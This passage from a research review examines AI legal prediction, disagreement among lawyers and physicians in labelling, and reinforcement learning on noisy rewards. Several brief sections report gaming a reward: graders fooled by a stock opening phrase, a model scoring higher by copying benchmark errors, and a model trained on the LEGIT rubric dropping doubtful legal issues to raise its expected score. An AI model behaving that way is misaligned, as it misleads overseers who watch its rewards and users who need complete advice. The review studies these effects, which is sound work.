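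The models agreed with each other on 70% to 79% of the answers, far more often than with the courts and well above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers suggest that the summaries may have favoured one side, or that the models had learned from similar legal texts. Agreement between models would therefore be poor evidence that they had predicted the ruling correctly.

There is little evidence that later models do better on divided cases. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested o1 on 50 of the questions and found it more stable than GPT-4o, but they did not measure whether its answers matched the courts' decisions.

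Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, on 22 recent free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. It was right on 82% with a simple prompt and 77%, one case fewer, with either of two more detailed ones. Always answering "violation" would also have scored 77%. Unlike a real forecaster, the model had the advantage of seeing the facts as the Court had written them and a list of the precedents the Court had cited.

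Law students rated the model's reasoning higher when its prompt set out the steps the Court follows, but its predictions did not improve. The cases were not selected for being divided, so the results can't show how GPT-5.4 would do on the 500 US appeals. Rerunning the questions on those appeals with current models would be a more direct test.

### Scoring a probability instead of an answer

When a case could go either way, marking a single answer right or wrong is a crude test. Suppose that plaintiffs win 55% of one kind of lawsuit and nothing in the record separates the winners from the losers. The best answer for each lawsuit is "the plaintiff wins", and it will be wrong 45% of the time. A forecaster who says "55%" can still be tested fairly, because about 55% of plaintiffs should win over many such lawsuits. Forecasters whose probabilities match the results are called well calibrated.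 On average, the lawyers in Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues' study were not well calibrated, because they expected to succeed 64% of the time but succeeded only 57% of the time.

Calibration alone isn't enough, because a forecaster can achieve it by giving the average win rate for every case. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, also rewards forecasters for telling cases apart. It counts a win as 1 and a loss as 0, takes the difference between the forecast and the result, and squares it. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of a win is q and the forecast is p, the average score is

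q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the forecaster's error, which is zero when the forecast equals the true chance. The second comes from the uncertainty of the case and raises every forecaster's score by the same amount. A forecaster therefore gains nothing on average by exaggerating or hiding doubt.

In a hypothetical set of 100 lawsuits, plaintiffs have a 90% chance of winning in 50 and a 55% chance in the other 50. Two forecasters predict that the plaintiff will win every case, so each is right about 72.5% of the time. One gives every plaintiff a 72.5% chance, while the other gives each plaintiff the correct 90% or 55%. Both are well calibrated, but their average Brier scores are 0.199 and 0.169 (lower is better). Only the second forecaster could tell a client which claims are safer, a difference that accuracy doesn't measure.

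A model's probabilities often need adjusting before they are useful. The probabilities from Xu and colleagues' model differed from its accuracy by about 24 points on average. Scaling down its confidence by a constant amount reduced this gap to 3 points without changing any of its answers. However, the scaling also lowered the model's confidence in cases where the judges were unanimous, and the average difference between its probabilities and the judges' votes in those cases grew from 25 to 37 points. A model's probabilities can therefore match its overall accuracy and still be a poor guide to which cases are easy.

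The 20 repeated answers in the US appeals experiment can serve as a rough measure of confidence. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer every time on 89% of the questions, yet it matched the court about 53% of the time. If we treat 20 identical answers as a forecast of 100%, its Brier score on those questions would be about 0.47, compared with 0.25 for a forecaster who always said 50%. This treatment is harsh, because the researchers had set the models to vary as little as possible, and a model can repeat an answer without being certain of it. Asking each model directly for a probability would be a fairer test.

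A good Brier score doesn't show how much a forecaster could still improve. A court decides each lawsuit only once, so nobody can observe its true chance of a win or calculate the lowest possible score. Researchers can establish that one forecaster is better than another on the same cases, but a forecaster who seems to have reached the limit may just not have read a document that someone else has.

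## Lawyers labelling court decisions and grading legal answers

A court's ruling eventually shows whether a forecast of a case's outcome was right, but no later event settles many other legal questions, such as which statute a judge relied on in a particular paragraph or whether a memo to a client was good. Researchers who test AI on these tasks have to ask lawyers, so the reference answers depend on how the lawyers read the question.

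### Articles that a court applies without naming them

French judges often apply a rule from the Civil Code without citing its number. Article 2274, for example, presumes good faith, so anyone who alleges bad faith must prove it. A lawyer who searches for "2274" will miss one decision that applied this rule, in which the court wrote that a debtor's growing rent arrears did not by themselves establish bad faith.

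Floro, Dhorasoo et al. (2026), in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, tested whether models can find such passages. They started with 182,155 recent decisions of first-instance civil courts and used a search model to match short passages with articles that the decision did not cite. OpenAI's o3 then checked the 40,566 resulting pairs, with instructions to answer no if in doubt, and accepted 4,206. One researcher picked 1,015 of those to cover as many articles as possible.

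Two lawyers separately decided whether each passage applied the article it was paired with. They agreed on 676 of the 1,015 pairs (66.6%), with a kappa of 0.33, close to the 0.36 for physicians grading chatbot answers. A third lawyer decided the 339 disputed pairs.

One of the first two lawyers was much stricter, accepting 508 pairs to the other's 681. They therefore disagreed on at least 173 pairs, about half of all their disputes. The third lawyer was stricter still on the disputed pairs, rejecting 314 of them (93%). As a result, accepting a pair only when both of the first two lawyers did would reproduce 990 of the 1,015 final labels. A third lawyer with a looser idea of what it means to "apply" an article would have produced a noticeably different benchmark.

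### Whether models fail where lawyers disagree

The researchers trained simple classifiers on the outputs of eight existing language models, plus a baseline that used only which words appeared. Their best ensemble combined four of the language models and matched the final label on 77% of pairs, with an F1 of 0.70.

The paper's title comes from the ensemble's false positives, the pairs it wrongly accepted. The lawyers had disputed 45 of these 66 pairs (68%), but they had also disputed 314 of the 565 pairs with a final label of "no" (56%). If the false positives had been spread evenly across those 565 pairs, about 37 would have been disputed, about eight fewer than the actual number.

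Floro and colleagues found that, among pairs labelled "no", the odds of a false positive were 1.83 times as high for disputed pairs as for agreed ones. For the nine individual models, this odds ratio ranged from 1.28 to 2.91 and was statistically significant for seven. Two further models of a different design had ratios of about 2.2 and 2.3. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for the length of the texts and the words they shared.

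However, false positives are fewer than a third of the ensemble's errors. Counting all of them gives a different result:

| Final label | Agreed pairs | Ensemble wrong | Disputed pairs | Ensemble wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 425 | 161 (38%) | 25 | 11 (44%) |
| No | 251 | 21 (8%) | 314 | 45 (14%) |
| All | 676 | 182 (27%) | 339 | 56 (17%) |

For each final label, the ensemble did worse on disputed pairs than on agreed ones, although the difference for "yes" could easily be chance. Overall, however, it did worse on agreed pairs. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because nearly all the disputed pairs ended up as "no", and the ensemble seldom got a "no" wrong. Of its 238 errors, 161 were missed applications that both lawyers had recognised, so disagreement between the lawyers cannot explain them.

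The ensemble was right on 83% of the disputed pairs, but a program that always answered "no" would have been right on 93%. The ensemble's lower error rate on these pairs therefore does not mean that it handled them well.

Floro and colleagues also found that the ensemble's confidence was unreliable on disputed pairs. When it gave a passage an 80% to 90% probability of applying the article, the final label was "yes" for 98% of the agreed pairs but only 38% of the disputed ones. They conclude that models remain confident while being wrong, but on every disputed pair, one of the first two lawyers gave the same answer as the ensemble. Its 45 false positives on those pairs counted as errors only because the third lawyer agreed with the other one.

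### The ensemble compared with the lawyers

The published counts also show how often each of the first two lawyers matched the final labels.

| | All pairs | Kappa | Disputed pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter lawyer | 91% | 0.82 | 73% |
| Less strict lawyer | 75% | 0.53 | 27% |
| Ensemble | 77% | 0.51 | 83% |

The ensemble matched the reference answers about as often as the less strict lawyer did, and ten percentage points more often than the two lawyers matched each other. The lawyers' agreement rate was therefore not an upper limit on the ensemble's score.

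Both the lawyers and the ensemble have an advantage in this comparison. Every pair on which the lawyers agreed counts as a match for both of them, because their agreement set the label. The ensemble learned from the final labels, so it could pick up the third lawyer's strictness, much as the model trained on a biopsy panel's answers could learn that panel's cutoffs. Comparing the ensemble with a fourth lawyer who took no part in the labelling would be fairer.

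The choice of reference labels can reverse a ranking of models. The researchers also gave the task to ten chat models without training them on the labels. LLaMA-3.1-8B, which accepted only 22% of the pairs, had the best accuracy of the ten against the final labels (65%) and the worst against the less strict lawyer's labels (47%). Gemma-2-27B accepted 94% of the pairs. Its accuracy was 49% against the final labels and 69% against that lawyer's, the best of the ten. Accepting every pair would have scored 67% against the same lawyer's labels, so Gemma's high score had little to do with legal skill.

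The study is limited as evidence about AI in law. All three lawyers are among the paper's authors. Because o3 had accepted every pair, each "no" in the benchmark is a case that o3 got wrong, which puts models that reason like o3 at a disadvantage.

The filter also lowered the lawyers' measured agreement below what it would be on ordinary passages. As a check, they labelled 100 pairs that o3 had rejected, and the first two lawyers agreed on 98. If that rate held for all the rejected pairs, the lawyers would agree on about 95% of the original 40,566. As with the biopsy slides, the agreement rate depends heavily on how many hard items the researchers include.

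The models were also small. The largest had 70 billion parameters, and the trained classifiers learned from about 800 examples at a time. The baseline that used only words was 71% accurate, compared with 77% for the ensemble. The ensemble's result is therefore weak evidence of what a leading model could do.

Despite the disputes, the models could produce a useful shortlist. When Floro and colleagues combined four chat models with text-matching scores to rank the pairs, 151 of the top 200 were correct (76%, compared with 44% in the whole set). Lawyers had disputed 29 of the 49 wrong ones, so a user checking the list would often reject borderline passages rather than obvious mistakes.

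### Core, penumbra, and the line between fact and law

Floro and colleagues explain the disputes using the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, author of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart held that a legal concept has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra in which its application is uncertain. If a by-law bans vehicles from a park, a car is in the core and an electric scooter may be in the penumbra. Two competent lawyers can disagree about the scooter without either making a mistake.

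The researchers suggest that borderline cases also change how judges write. A judge can just state that the rule applies in a clear case, but has to go through the facts first in a borderline one, and the sentence that decides the matter then reads like a finding of fact.

One disputed passage concerned Article 1219, which lets a party withhold its side of a contract if the other side's failure is serious enough. The court wrote that no one had proved a company was permanently without electricity, so refusing to perform at all was not justified. The stricter lawyer did not count this as applying the article, but the other two did, because the court was in effect asking whether the failure was serious enough.

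The third lawyer recorded a reason for each rejection. The most common, given in 147 of the 339 disputes (43%), was that the passage only described facts or a party's claims. In 61 (18%), a special set of rules applied instead of the Civil Code, and 106 (31%) fell into a catch-all category.

Hart's idea of the penumbra fits only some of the lawyers' disagreements. It concerns whether a rule covers a situation, whereas the lawyers had to decide whether a court had used the rule, which is partly a matter of careful reading. In one disputed passage, a woman denies that she gave up her right to argue that a claim came too late. The stricter lawyer accepted the passage because it states the test in Article 2251 for giving up that right. But the passage reports the woman's argument, which the judge did not adopt, so accepting it looks more like a mistake than a judgement on a hard question of law.

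Another dispute was over whether the separate rules for consumer credit displace the Civil Code's rules on written proof, a question a specialist could probably settle. If the lawyers had discussed their disputes, as the retina specialists did, they might have separated the slips from the hard questions. Floro and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the remaining difficulty reflects real legal ambiguity.

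### Grading exam answers

Lawyers who give yes-or-no labels must choose one even when an item is borderline. Numerical grades allow partial credit, but two graders can differ in how strict they are as well as in which answers they prefer.

*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. Three legal experts separately graded the same 50 answers from 0 to 10 after brief instructions. On average, the correlation between two experts' grades was 0.70, weighted kappa was 0.49, and their grades differed by 1.95 points.

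Correlation measures whether two graders' marks rise and fall together. If one expert gives three answers 8, 6 and 4, and another gives them 6, 4 and 2, the correlation is a perfect 1 although they never award the same grade. Weighted kappa counts the two-point difference as disagreement. The gap between the correlation of 0.70 and the weighted kappa of 0.49 suggests that the experts agreed more about which answers were stronger than about how many points to give.

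A two-point difference in grading matters to a student but much less to a benchmark with 2,541 test questions, because random differences largely cancel out in the average. Fan and colleagues could easily separate GPT-5, at 70.2 out of 100, from GPT-4o, at 56.9. Differences in strictness do not cancel out, so a harsher grader would lower every model's score.

Three models, not lawyers, graded those 2,541 answers, and the benchmark uses the lowest of their three grades. To check this method, the researchers compared both the models' grade and one expert's grade with the average of the other two experts' grades. The models' grade was closer to that average in 34 to 37 of the 50 cases, depending on which expert was left out. However, the researchers had tried several models and combinations on the same 50 answers, so the one they chose may do somewhat worse on new answers. Individual models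 differed most from the human grades on answers that the experts themselves disagreed about.

*GREEKBARBENCH* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) is a similar study of the Greek bar exam. Two licensed lawyers graded five models' answers to 87 questions against reference answers. They gave each answer separate marks from 1 to 10 for its handling of the facts, its citations of statutes and its analysis. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74.

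Separating the three marks may have helped the graders agree, because a grader who likes the analysis can still mark down a wrong citation. But the two lawyers had also helped to design the scale, so they shared an understanding of it that outside graders would lack. One of the three exams also had answers from Llama-3.1-70B, which did badly and sometimes gave no usable answer. Graders agree more easily when some answers are plainly bad.

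The two lawyers also marked the parts of each reference answer that a good reply should cover. Chlapanis and colleagues tested these markings only on model graders. They scored each grader by how closely its confidence that one model beats another matched the lawyers' confidence, where 1 is a perfect match. The markings raised GPT-4.1-mini's score from 0.72 to 0.86, about equal to the 0.85 the two lawyers scored against each other. The score of the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano fell from 0.54 to 0.37, so detailed guidance seems to help only a grader that can follow it.

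### Choosing the better of two texts

A grader who picks the better of two texts does not have to decide how strict to be. Education researchers have long used this method, and their studies of essays have found that people judge more reliably when comparing two pieces of work than when scoring each one.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) found little agreement between two law graduates who compared legal arguments. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides of 15 appeals that had divided the judges who heard them. The graduates read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and from each pair chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs (56%), with a kappa of 0.12. By chance alone, they would have agreed on 100 or more about 8% of the time.

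Both graduates still chose GPT-5.1's arguments more often than any other model's, in 66% and 59% of the comparisons that included GPT-5.1. Of the other three models, one graduate ranked Gemini 3 Pro clearly last, while the other found all three almost equal.

In the same study, two research assistants read 50 arguments and classified the first, last and main point in each by type, such as an appeal to a statute's wording or to its purpose. Kappa was 0.42 to 0.49. When they counted the separate arguments in each text, they gave the same number for only one text in 50, because one of them consistently grouped points that the other counted separately. A more precise definition of an argument would probably have removed much of that disagreement.

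*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for lawyers to judge legal documents, scoring them against an expert-written rubric and comparing them in pairs. It used 30 tasks from a benchmark made by the legal AI company Harvey, such as drafting a transaction checklist or answering a summary judgment brief. Court results would have been a poor measure of quality on such tasks, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts, so the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write each document at three levels of quality, described as excellent, good and intermediate. Then 51 practising lawyers judged the documents, each using only one of the two methods on any given task.

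| | Rubric | Side-by-side comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality document came out ahead | 54% | 67% |
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgments | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Pooling the comparisons explains the jump from 67% to an almost perfect order. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels. If each lawyer independently picks the better document 67% of the time, a majority of 17 will pick it about 93% of the time.

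The rubrics did badly partly because they rarely distinguished the documents. In about three-quarters of the comparisons between two quality levels on a single criterion, both documents earned the same points. The prompts had varied qualities such as depth and nuance, while the rubrics listed specific items a document should contain, so the test may have favoured comparison over rubrics. The intended order is also an imperfect reference answer, since a model told to write an "excellent" document may not write a better one. GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent version to the good one only 69 times out of 100.

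Some of the lawyers' agreement may also reflect a shared habit of preferring longer documents. The better documents tended to be longer, so Yang and colleagues regenerated the lower-quality document in 300 pairs to reverse which one was longer, and asked the lawyers to compare them again. They estimate that about two-thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the higher-quality document was associated with length, assuming that extra length helps better and worse documents equally. The lawyers were not necessarily wrong to prefer longer documents, because thoroughness takes space.

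### Which way of asking yields more agreement

| What the lawyers did | Study | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gave three marks per answer, with a reference answer | Chlapanis and colleagues | Alpha 0.74 |
| Gave one grade from 0 to 10 | Fan and colleagues | Weighted kappa 0.49 |
| Named the type of argument | Suttle and Lillis | Kappa 0.42–0.49 |
| Decided whether a passage applies an article | Floro and colleagues | Kappa 0.33 |
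| Chose the more persuasive argument | Suttle and Lillis | Kappa 0.12 |
| Chose the better document | Yang and colleagues | 66% match with the majority of the other lawyers |

Lawyers agreed most when they graded on separate scales with a reference answer, and least when they chose between two texts on overall impression. The 66% in the last row is the rate of matching a majority, so it overstates how consistent the lawyers were. If each lawyer independently picks the better document 67% of the time, two lawyers will agree on about 56% of comparisons, the same rate as the two law graduates. The actual agreement rate could be higher if some comparisons were much easier than others.

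Differences in the material may explain much of this ranking. The Greek answers ranged from very poor to good, while the legal documents all came from one model and the persuasive arguments came from four capable ones. Lawyers might agree just as little about the documents and arguments if they graded them on a scale. The measures also differ, since alpha and weighted kappa give partial credit for close grades, which is impossible when lawyers choose between two options.

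A benchmark that reports whether an answer is right needs lawyers who agree on that answer. A narrow question, written definitions and a reference answer help them agree, although agreement reached this way does not make the answer right. Side-by-side comparison is a poor way to settle a single case, but it can rank systems well if many lawyers take part. It also takes less of their time. Yang and colleagues did not test which kind of judgment works better as a reward for training a model.

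## Reinforcement learning when experts dispute the reward

A model trained on labelled photographs learns directly from the experts' answers. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the rewards for its own attempts, so an expert's mistake affects it through those rewards.

### Where a mistake enters the reward

For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's final answer with the reference answer and awards 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, has the model attempt the same problem several times and weights each attempt by its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts get a weight of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight earn the same reward, every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

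A program that grades answers may misgrade them because the reference answer is wrong or because a correct answer is in an unfamiliar form. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, cite an analysis of a mathematics training set in which more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based program had rejected were correct.

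For a multiple-choice medical question, the grading program only has to compare letters, so almost every grading mistake comes from the answer key. If the key lists B and the right treatment is C, every attempt that picks C gets no reward. With only four or five options, the model will also pick B sooner or later and be rewarded for it.

A free-text answer needs a rubric and a grader, and either can introduce mistakes. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, two OpenAI models read reference answers to medical and scientific questions and wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each, marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. If the reference answer is wrong, the criteria will be too. The grader can also be fooled. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which model graders accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. But a mistake in one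 of ten equally weighted criteria changes the reward by a tenth, while a wrong answer key reverses it.

Rubrics can also help when a program can check the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning, which a right-or-wrong reward on the final answer would accept. It also cites an experiment in which combining checked answers with rubric rewards worked better than using either alone.

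### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a grader makes random mistakes on 20% of answers. A right answer then earns an average of 0.8 points and a wrong one 0.2, so the right answer is still worth more. Cai and colleagues give the general formula. If the grader accepts wrong answers at a rate f and rejects right ones at a rate m, then

average reward = (1 − f − m) × true reward + f.

Here the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.6, so the model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. If about half of its attempts are right, it needs roughly 1/0.6² = 2.8 times as many graded attempts to learn as reliably. The direction reverses only if f and m add up to more than 1.

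The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many more judgments training would need when physicians disagree. On HealthBench, a second physician answered "met" in about 85% of the cases where the first had answered "met" and 49% of those where the first had answered "not met". If we treat the first physician as correct and the second as the grader, the gap is 0.36, and training would need about eight times as many judgments as with a perfect grader.

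The formula assumes that mistakes do not depend on the content of the answer. Suppose a doctor writes reference answers for 1,000 yes-or-no questions about drug doses and gets 200 wrong by forgetting that patients with weak kidneys need less of certain drugs.

| What the model does | Average reward | Truly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct answer every time | 0.80 | 100% |
| Copies the doctor's mistake for kidney patients | 1.00 | 80% |

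Training favours the second model. If the 200 mistakes had been random, the best general rule would still have been the correct one, as with the mislabelled digits.

A careless grader may reject a right answer once and accept it the next time, but a wrong reference answer penalises the right answer on every attempt at that question. The model can recover only by learning from other questions. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a small model trained on mathematics problems, half of which had wrong reference answers. Early in training, the model's accuracy rose about equally on both halves, because what it learned from the correct half carried over. Later, its accuracy on the problems with wrong reference answers fell behind.

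### Training on deliberately wrong answers

Shao and colleagues (2025) reported that a model trained on entirely wrong answers to mathematics problems scored within 5% of one trained on correct answers, which suggested that the quality of the reference answers hardly mattered. Zhu and Kang (2026) examined 20 of the supposedly wrong answers in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had not recognised an equivalent form. They removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems whose answers were wrong.

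Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, scored 8.5% to 10.0% lower after training on these answers than after training on correct ones. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. The drop grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5% when a tenth were wrong to 9.8% when all were.

The wrong answers in this experiment were the model's own earlier mistakes, so it could easily produce them again. The model earned 149% more reward on average than when it trained on correct answers, even though it was learning less, and its reasoning became shorter. Developers who watched only the reward would have thought the training was going well.

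Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found more tolerance of wrong answers. They replaced a share of the reference answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer and tested seven combinations of model and subject. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, results in most combinations stayed close to those from correct answers. Qwen models tolerated 70% in mathematics and science. Results worsened from 50% for Qwen models on graph puzzles and for Llama models (from Meta) in mathematics and science.

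The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, since a loss of a point or two can be measurable and still count as close. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between models mainly to what each had learned before reinforcement learning. When they first trained a small Llama model on extra mathematical text and worked reasoning examples, it learned even with 70% of the reference answers wrong. Thorough earlier training in a subject seems to make a model less sensitive to bad rewards. If the same holds in medicine, the harm from an expert's mistakes will depend partly on the model's earlier training.

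The effect of a wrong reference answer also depends on whether the model can produce that answer. Yang and colleagues replaced some reference answers with strings that their model would almost never write. Every attempt at such a problem earns 0, so the model learns nothing from it but is not misled. The replacements still hurt when there were only 800 training problems. The model's average score on six mathematics tests was 44.5 with a tenth of the answers replaced and 36.1 with half replaced, compared with 24.8 before training. An expert's mistake on a multiple-choice question can mislead the model, because the model can always choose the wrong letter.

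Real human errors had effects of a similar size. Zhu and Kang took 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset for turning plain-language questions into database queries. They corrected mistakes in 372 of the reference queries (62%), then trained five models on each version. The models trained on the original queries scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower.

### Retraining on corrected medical scores

Doctors often condense a patient's data into a score. The LACE score, for example, estimates the risk that a patient will soon return to hospital. A patient who stayed four days (4 points) after an emergency admission (3 points), with other illnesses worth 2 points and two recent emergency visits (2 points), scores 11. MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can calculate such scores from a patient's notes. It has about 11,000 items covering 55 calculators. GPT-4 extracted the data for the reference answers, and scripts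 did the arithmetic.

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, found several kinds of mistake in those answers. GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin in one case. A script counted one part of a coma score twice, and another item required a correction meant for high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was low.

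To recompute the scores, the researchers ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro five times on each item, with a search engine and a calculator but without the original answer. They kept a result if at least four runs agreed, or if three agreed and another came close. This gave answers for 887 of the 1,047 test items. For 286 of these, the new answer either differed from the original by more than 5% or was that the score couldn't be computed from the notes. Three physicians then recalculated 50 of the items with the largest differences, one physician per item. The physicians' answers matched the new ones on 37 items and the original ones on 10.

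Ye and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on the same 4,593 items, one rewarded for matching the original answers and the other for matching the recomputed answers.

| Test | Trained on original answers | Trained on recomputed answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items, scored against the physicians' answers | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 items, scored against the recomputed answers | 62.6% | 71.4% |

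Both copies scored 28% on the physicians' 50 items before training, so even training on the original answers helped. On related medical tests, training on the recomputed answers gave an advantage of only about one percentage point.

The 13.5-point gap on the first test amounts to about seven items out of 50, and the researchers had chosen all 50 for their large differences. The reported interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points is too narrow for such a small test and probably reflects variation between saved versions of the models. The second test is larger, but its reference answers came from the same process as the training answers, so the second copy may have gained partly by learning Gemini's conventions. Its training also rewarded it for answering "unknown" on items that lacked information, which the original answers never allowed, and this may account for some of its lead.

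The original answers also limited the scores of stronger models. Only 601 of the 887 original answers matched the recomputed ones, so a model that gave every recomputed answer would score 68% against the originals. Four leading models from early 2026 scored 62.5% to 69.4% against the original answers and 16 to 23 points higher against the recomputed ones. Their scores on the original benchmark were therefore close to that 68%, even though they still made mistakes.

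A model can score above that ceiling by learning the errors in the original answers. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), another audit, lists a published score of 73.95% for a model trained by reinforcement learning on those answers. A model that gave the recomputed answers would score at most 73% on the full test, even if the original answers were right on all 160 items that Ye and colleagues could not settle. The gap is only about one percentage point and some recomputed answers are wrong, but faulty scripts repeat their mistakes, which makes the mistakes easy to learn.

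### Disputed answers

Most of these corrections had little to do with expert disagreement. Any physician would agree that an albumin value copied from the haemoglobin line is wrong. For the database queries, Zhu and Kang had one researcher correct each query and another check it, and the two disagreed only twice. Both experiments therefore show the harm done by reference answers that people can agree are wrong once they look closely.

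The physicians' comments on MedCalc-Bench describe a different problem, which is that some questions are ambiguous. Some notes cover weeks of treatment, and the question does not specify whether the score should describe the patient on arrival, at the worst point or at discharge. Other answers depend on which guideline a doctor follows. To compare opioid doses, doctors convert each drug to an equivalent dose of morphine. Older US guidance multiplied a daily methadone dose above 60 mg by 12, while the current guidance multiplies it by 4.7. A patient on 70 mg a day therefore takes the equivalent of 840 mg of morphine under the older rule and 329 mg under the current one. Some states still appear to use the older rule.

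If the reference answer is 840, a model that answers 329 gets no reward, and training teaches it the older rule. Some qualified doctors would also answer 840, so this is not an error in the same sense as the kidney mistake. But the model may never learn that there are two rules, or to ask which one applies. Adding the date or the guideline to the question would remove the dispute without changing the training method.

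The MedCalc-Bench experiment gives little evidence about how such disputes affect learning. The researchers dropped 590 of the 5,183 training items they had sampled because the five runs did not agree closely enough, and the dropped items probably included many of the disputed ones.

### Rubrics from court rulings

In law, a rubric can be based on a court's ruling. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, turned 24,406 Korean district court judgments into a dataset called LEGIT. A language model extracted from each judgment the issues the parties had argued and the court's conclusion on each. In an insurance claim over a death, for instance, the main issue is whether the policy covers the event, which depends on whether the event was sudden, accidental and external.

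The model being tested receives the facts and the claim and must predict the court's order. It earns 5 points for the right order, up to 2 for raising the issues the court dealt with, and up to 3 for reaching the court's conclusion on them. If a case has four issues and the model gets the order right, raises three issues and reaches the court's conclusion on two, it earns 5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 8 points.

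Two groups of licensed lawyers graded answers to 44 of the problems, and their scores agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. Agreement between the stronger language models and the lawyers was lower, at 0.62 to 0.74, and these models tended to grade too generously because they accepted legal concepts that were similar to the correct ones but not the same. Agreement was 0.53 for Gemma-3-12B, a smaller Google model, and 0.20 for its 4B version. A small model used as a grader can therefore supply a much noisier reward than the lawyers' agreement would suggest.

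Lee and colleagues then trained Gemma-3-4B with these scores as its reward. A larger Gemma model graded during training, and Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the final test, so that the trained model could not score well just by exploiting quirks in the training grader. The trained model became better at predicting the order and reaching the right conclusions, but it raised fewer of the issues.

The point scheme helps explain this. In a case with four issues, raising one more issue earns 0.5 points if the model then gets it wrong. If the mistake lowers the chance of a correct order by more than 10 percentage points, the model earns more on average by leaving the issue out. A lawyer would usually want to hear about a doubtful issue. This loss came from the rubric's weights, and the lawyers' close agreement on how to apply the rubric did not prevent it. Giving the model relevant statutes and precedents,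 without any training, improved all three parts of the score.

LEGIT also excludes judgments whose outcome was at the judge's discretion, such as criminal sentences, where judges have the most room to disagree. The training result shows that court rulings can provide a useful reward where the law is fairly definite, but not what a model would learn from rulings in cases that another judge could properly have decided differently.

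### How well the remedies work

Using the majority grade of three doctors who are each right 80% of the time, instead of one such doctor's grade, raises accuracy to 89.6%, as in the earlier table, and widens the gap between the average rewards for right and wrong answers from 0.6 to 0.79. But the same three opinions could instead cover three questions, with one opinion each. As before, the usefulness of a question grows with the square of the gap, so three questions with one opinion each are worth 3 × 0.36 = 1.08, compared with 0.63 for one question with three. The extra opinions are more useful for the test set, or for finding mistakes that follow a pattern. This fits the finding that more grades per retinal photograph improved the scoring of a network but not its training.

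Repeated runs of one model are a weaker form of the same remedy. They removed many errors from MedCalc-Bench, but Ye and colleagues warn that all five runs used the same model and prompt, so a vote would not catch a scoring rule misread in every run.

If developers know how often a grader errs, they can in principle adjust the rewards to cancel the average effect of its errors. If the grader rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, replacing a reward of 1 with 1.33 and a reward of 0 with −0.33 restores the average to 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. Cai and colleagues report that corrections of this kind brought training on noisy rewards almost to the level of training on clean ones. Zhu and Kang tried one of these corrections using the true error rate, but it gave no consistent improvement when half of the reference answers were wrong, and it did not help with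 the human errors in the database queries. The method assumes that errors are unrelated to the question, but a wrong reference answer affects the same question every time it is graded. Cai and colleagues still found a benefit when they tested some violations of this assumption, so the disagreement is not settled.

**Replacing suspect answers.** Yang and colleagues replaced a reference answer with the model's own most common answer if that answer had stayed the most common over many rounds of training and was becoming more so. When half of the reference answers had been corrupted into strings the model would almost never write, this raised its average score on the six tests from 36.1 to 44.9. Across all the error rates they tried, the average gain was 3.6 points for such strings and 3.9 for wrong answers that the model could produce. The method works only if the model is more likely to find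 the right answer than the wrong one. Rahman and colleagues went further and used the model's own majority answer as the only reward. The models specialised in mathematics improved, but the others failed, in one case by converging on a single answer that always matched the majority. A medical model that shares its teachers' mistakes would be bad at identifying which reference answers to replace.

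Both Ye and colleagues and Lee and colleagues dropped disputed items from training, but neither group trained a second model with those items left in, so the benefit is unknown. Dropping them also means the model gets no practice on the cases where doctors and lawyers most need help. Rewarding the answer "unknown" when the notes lack essential information keeps some of these items in use and teaches the model to respond as a careful doctor would.

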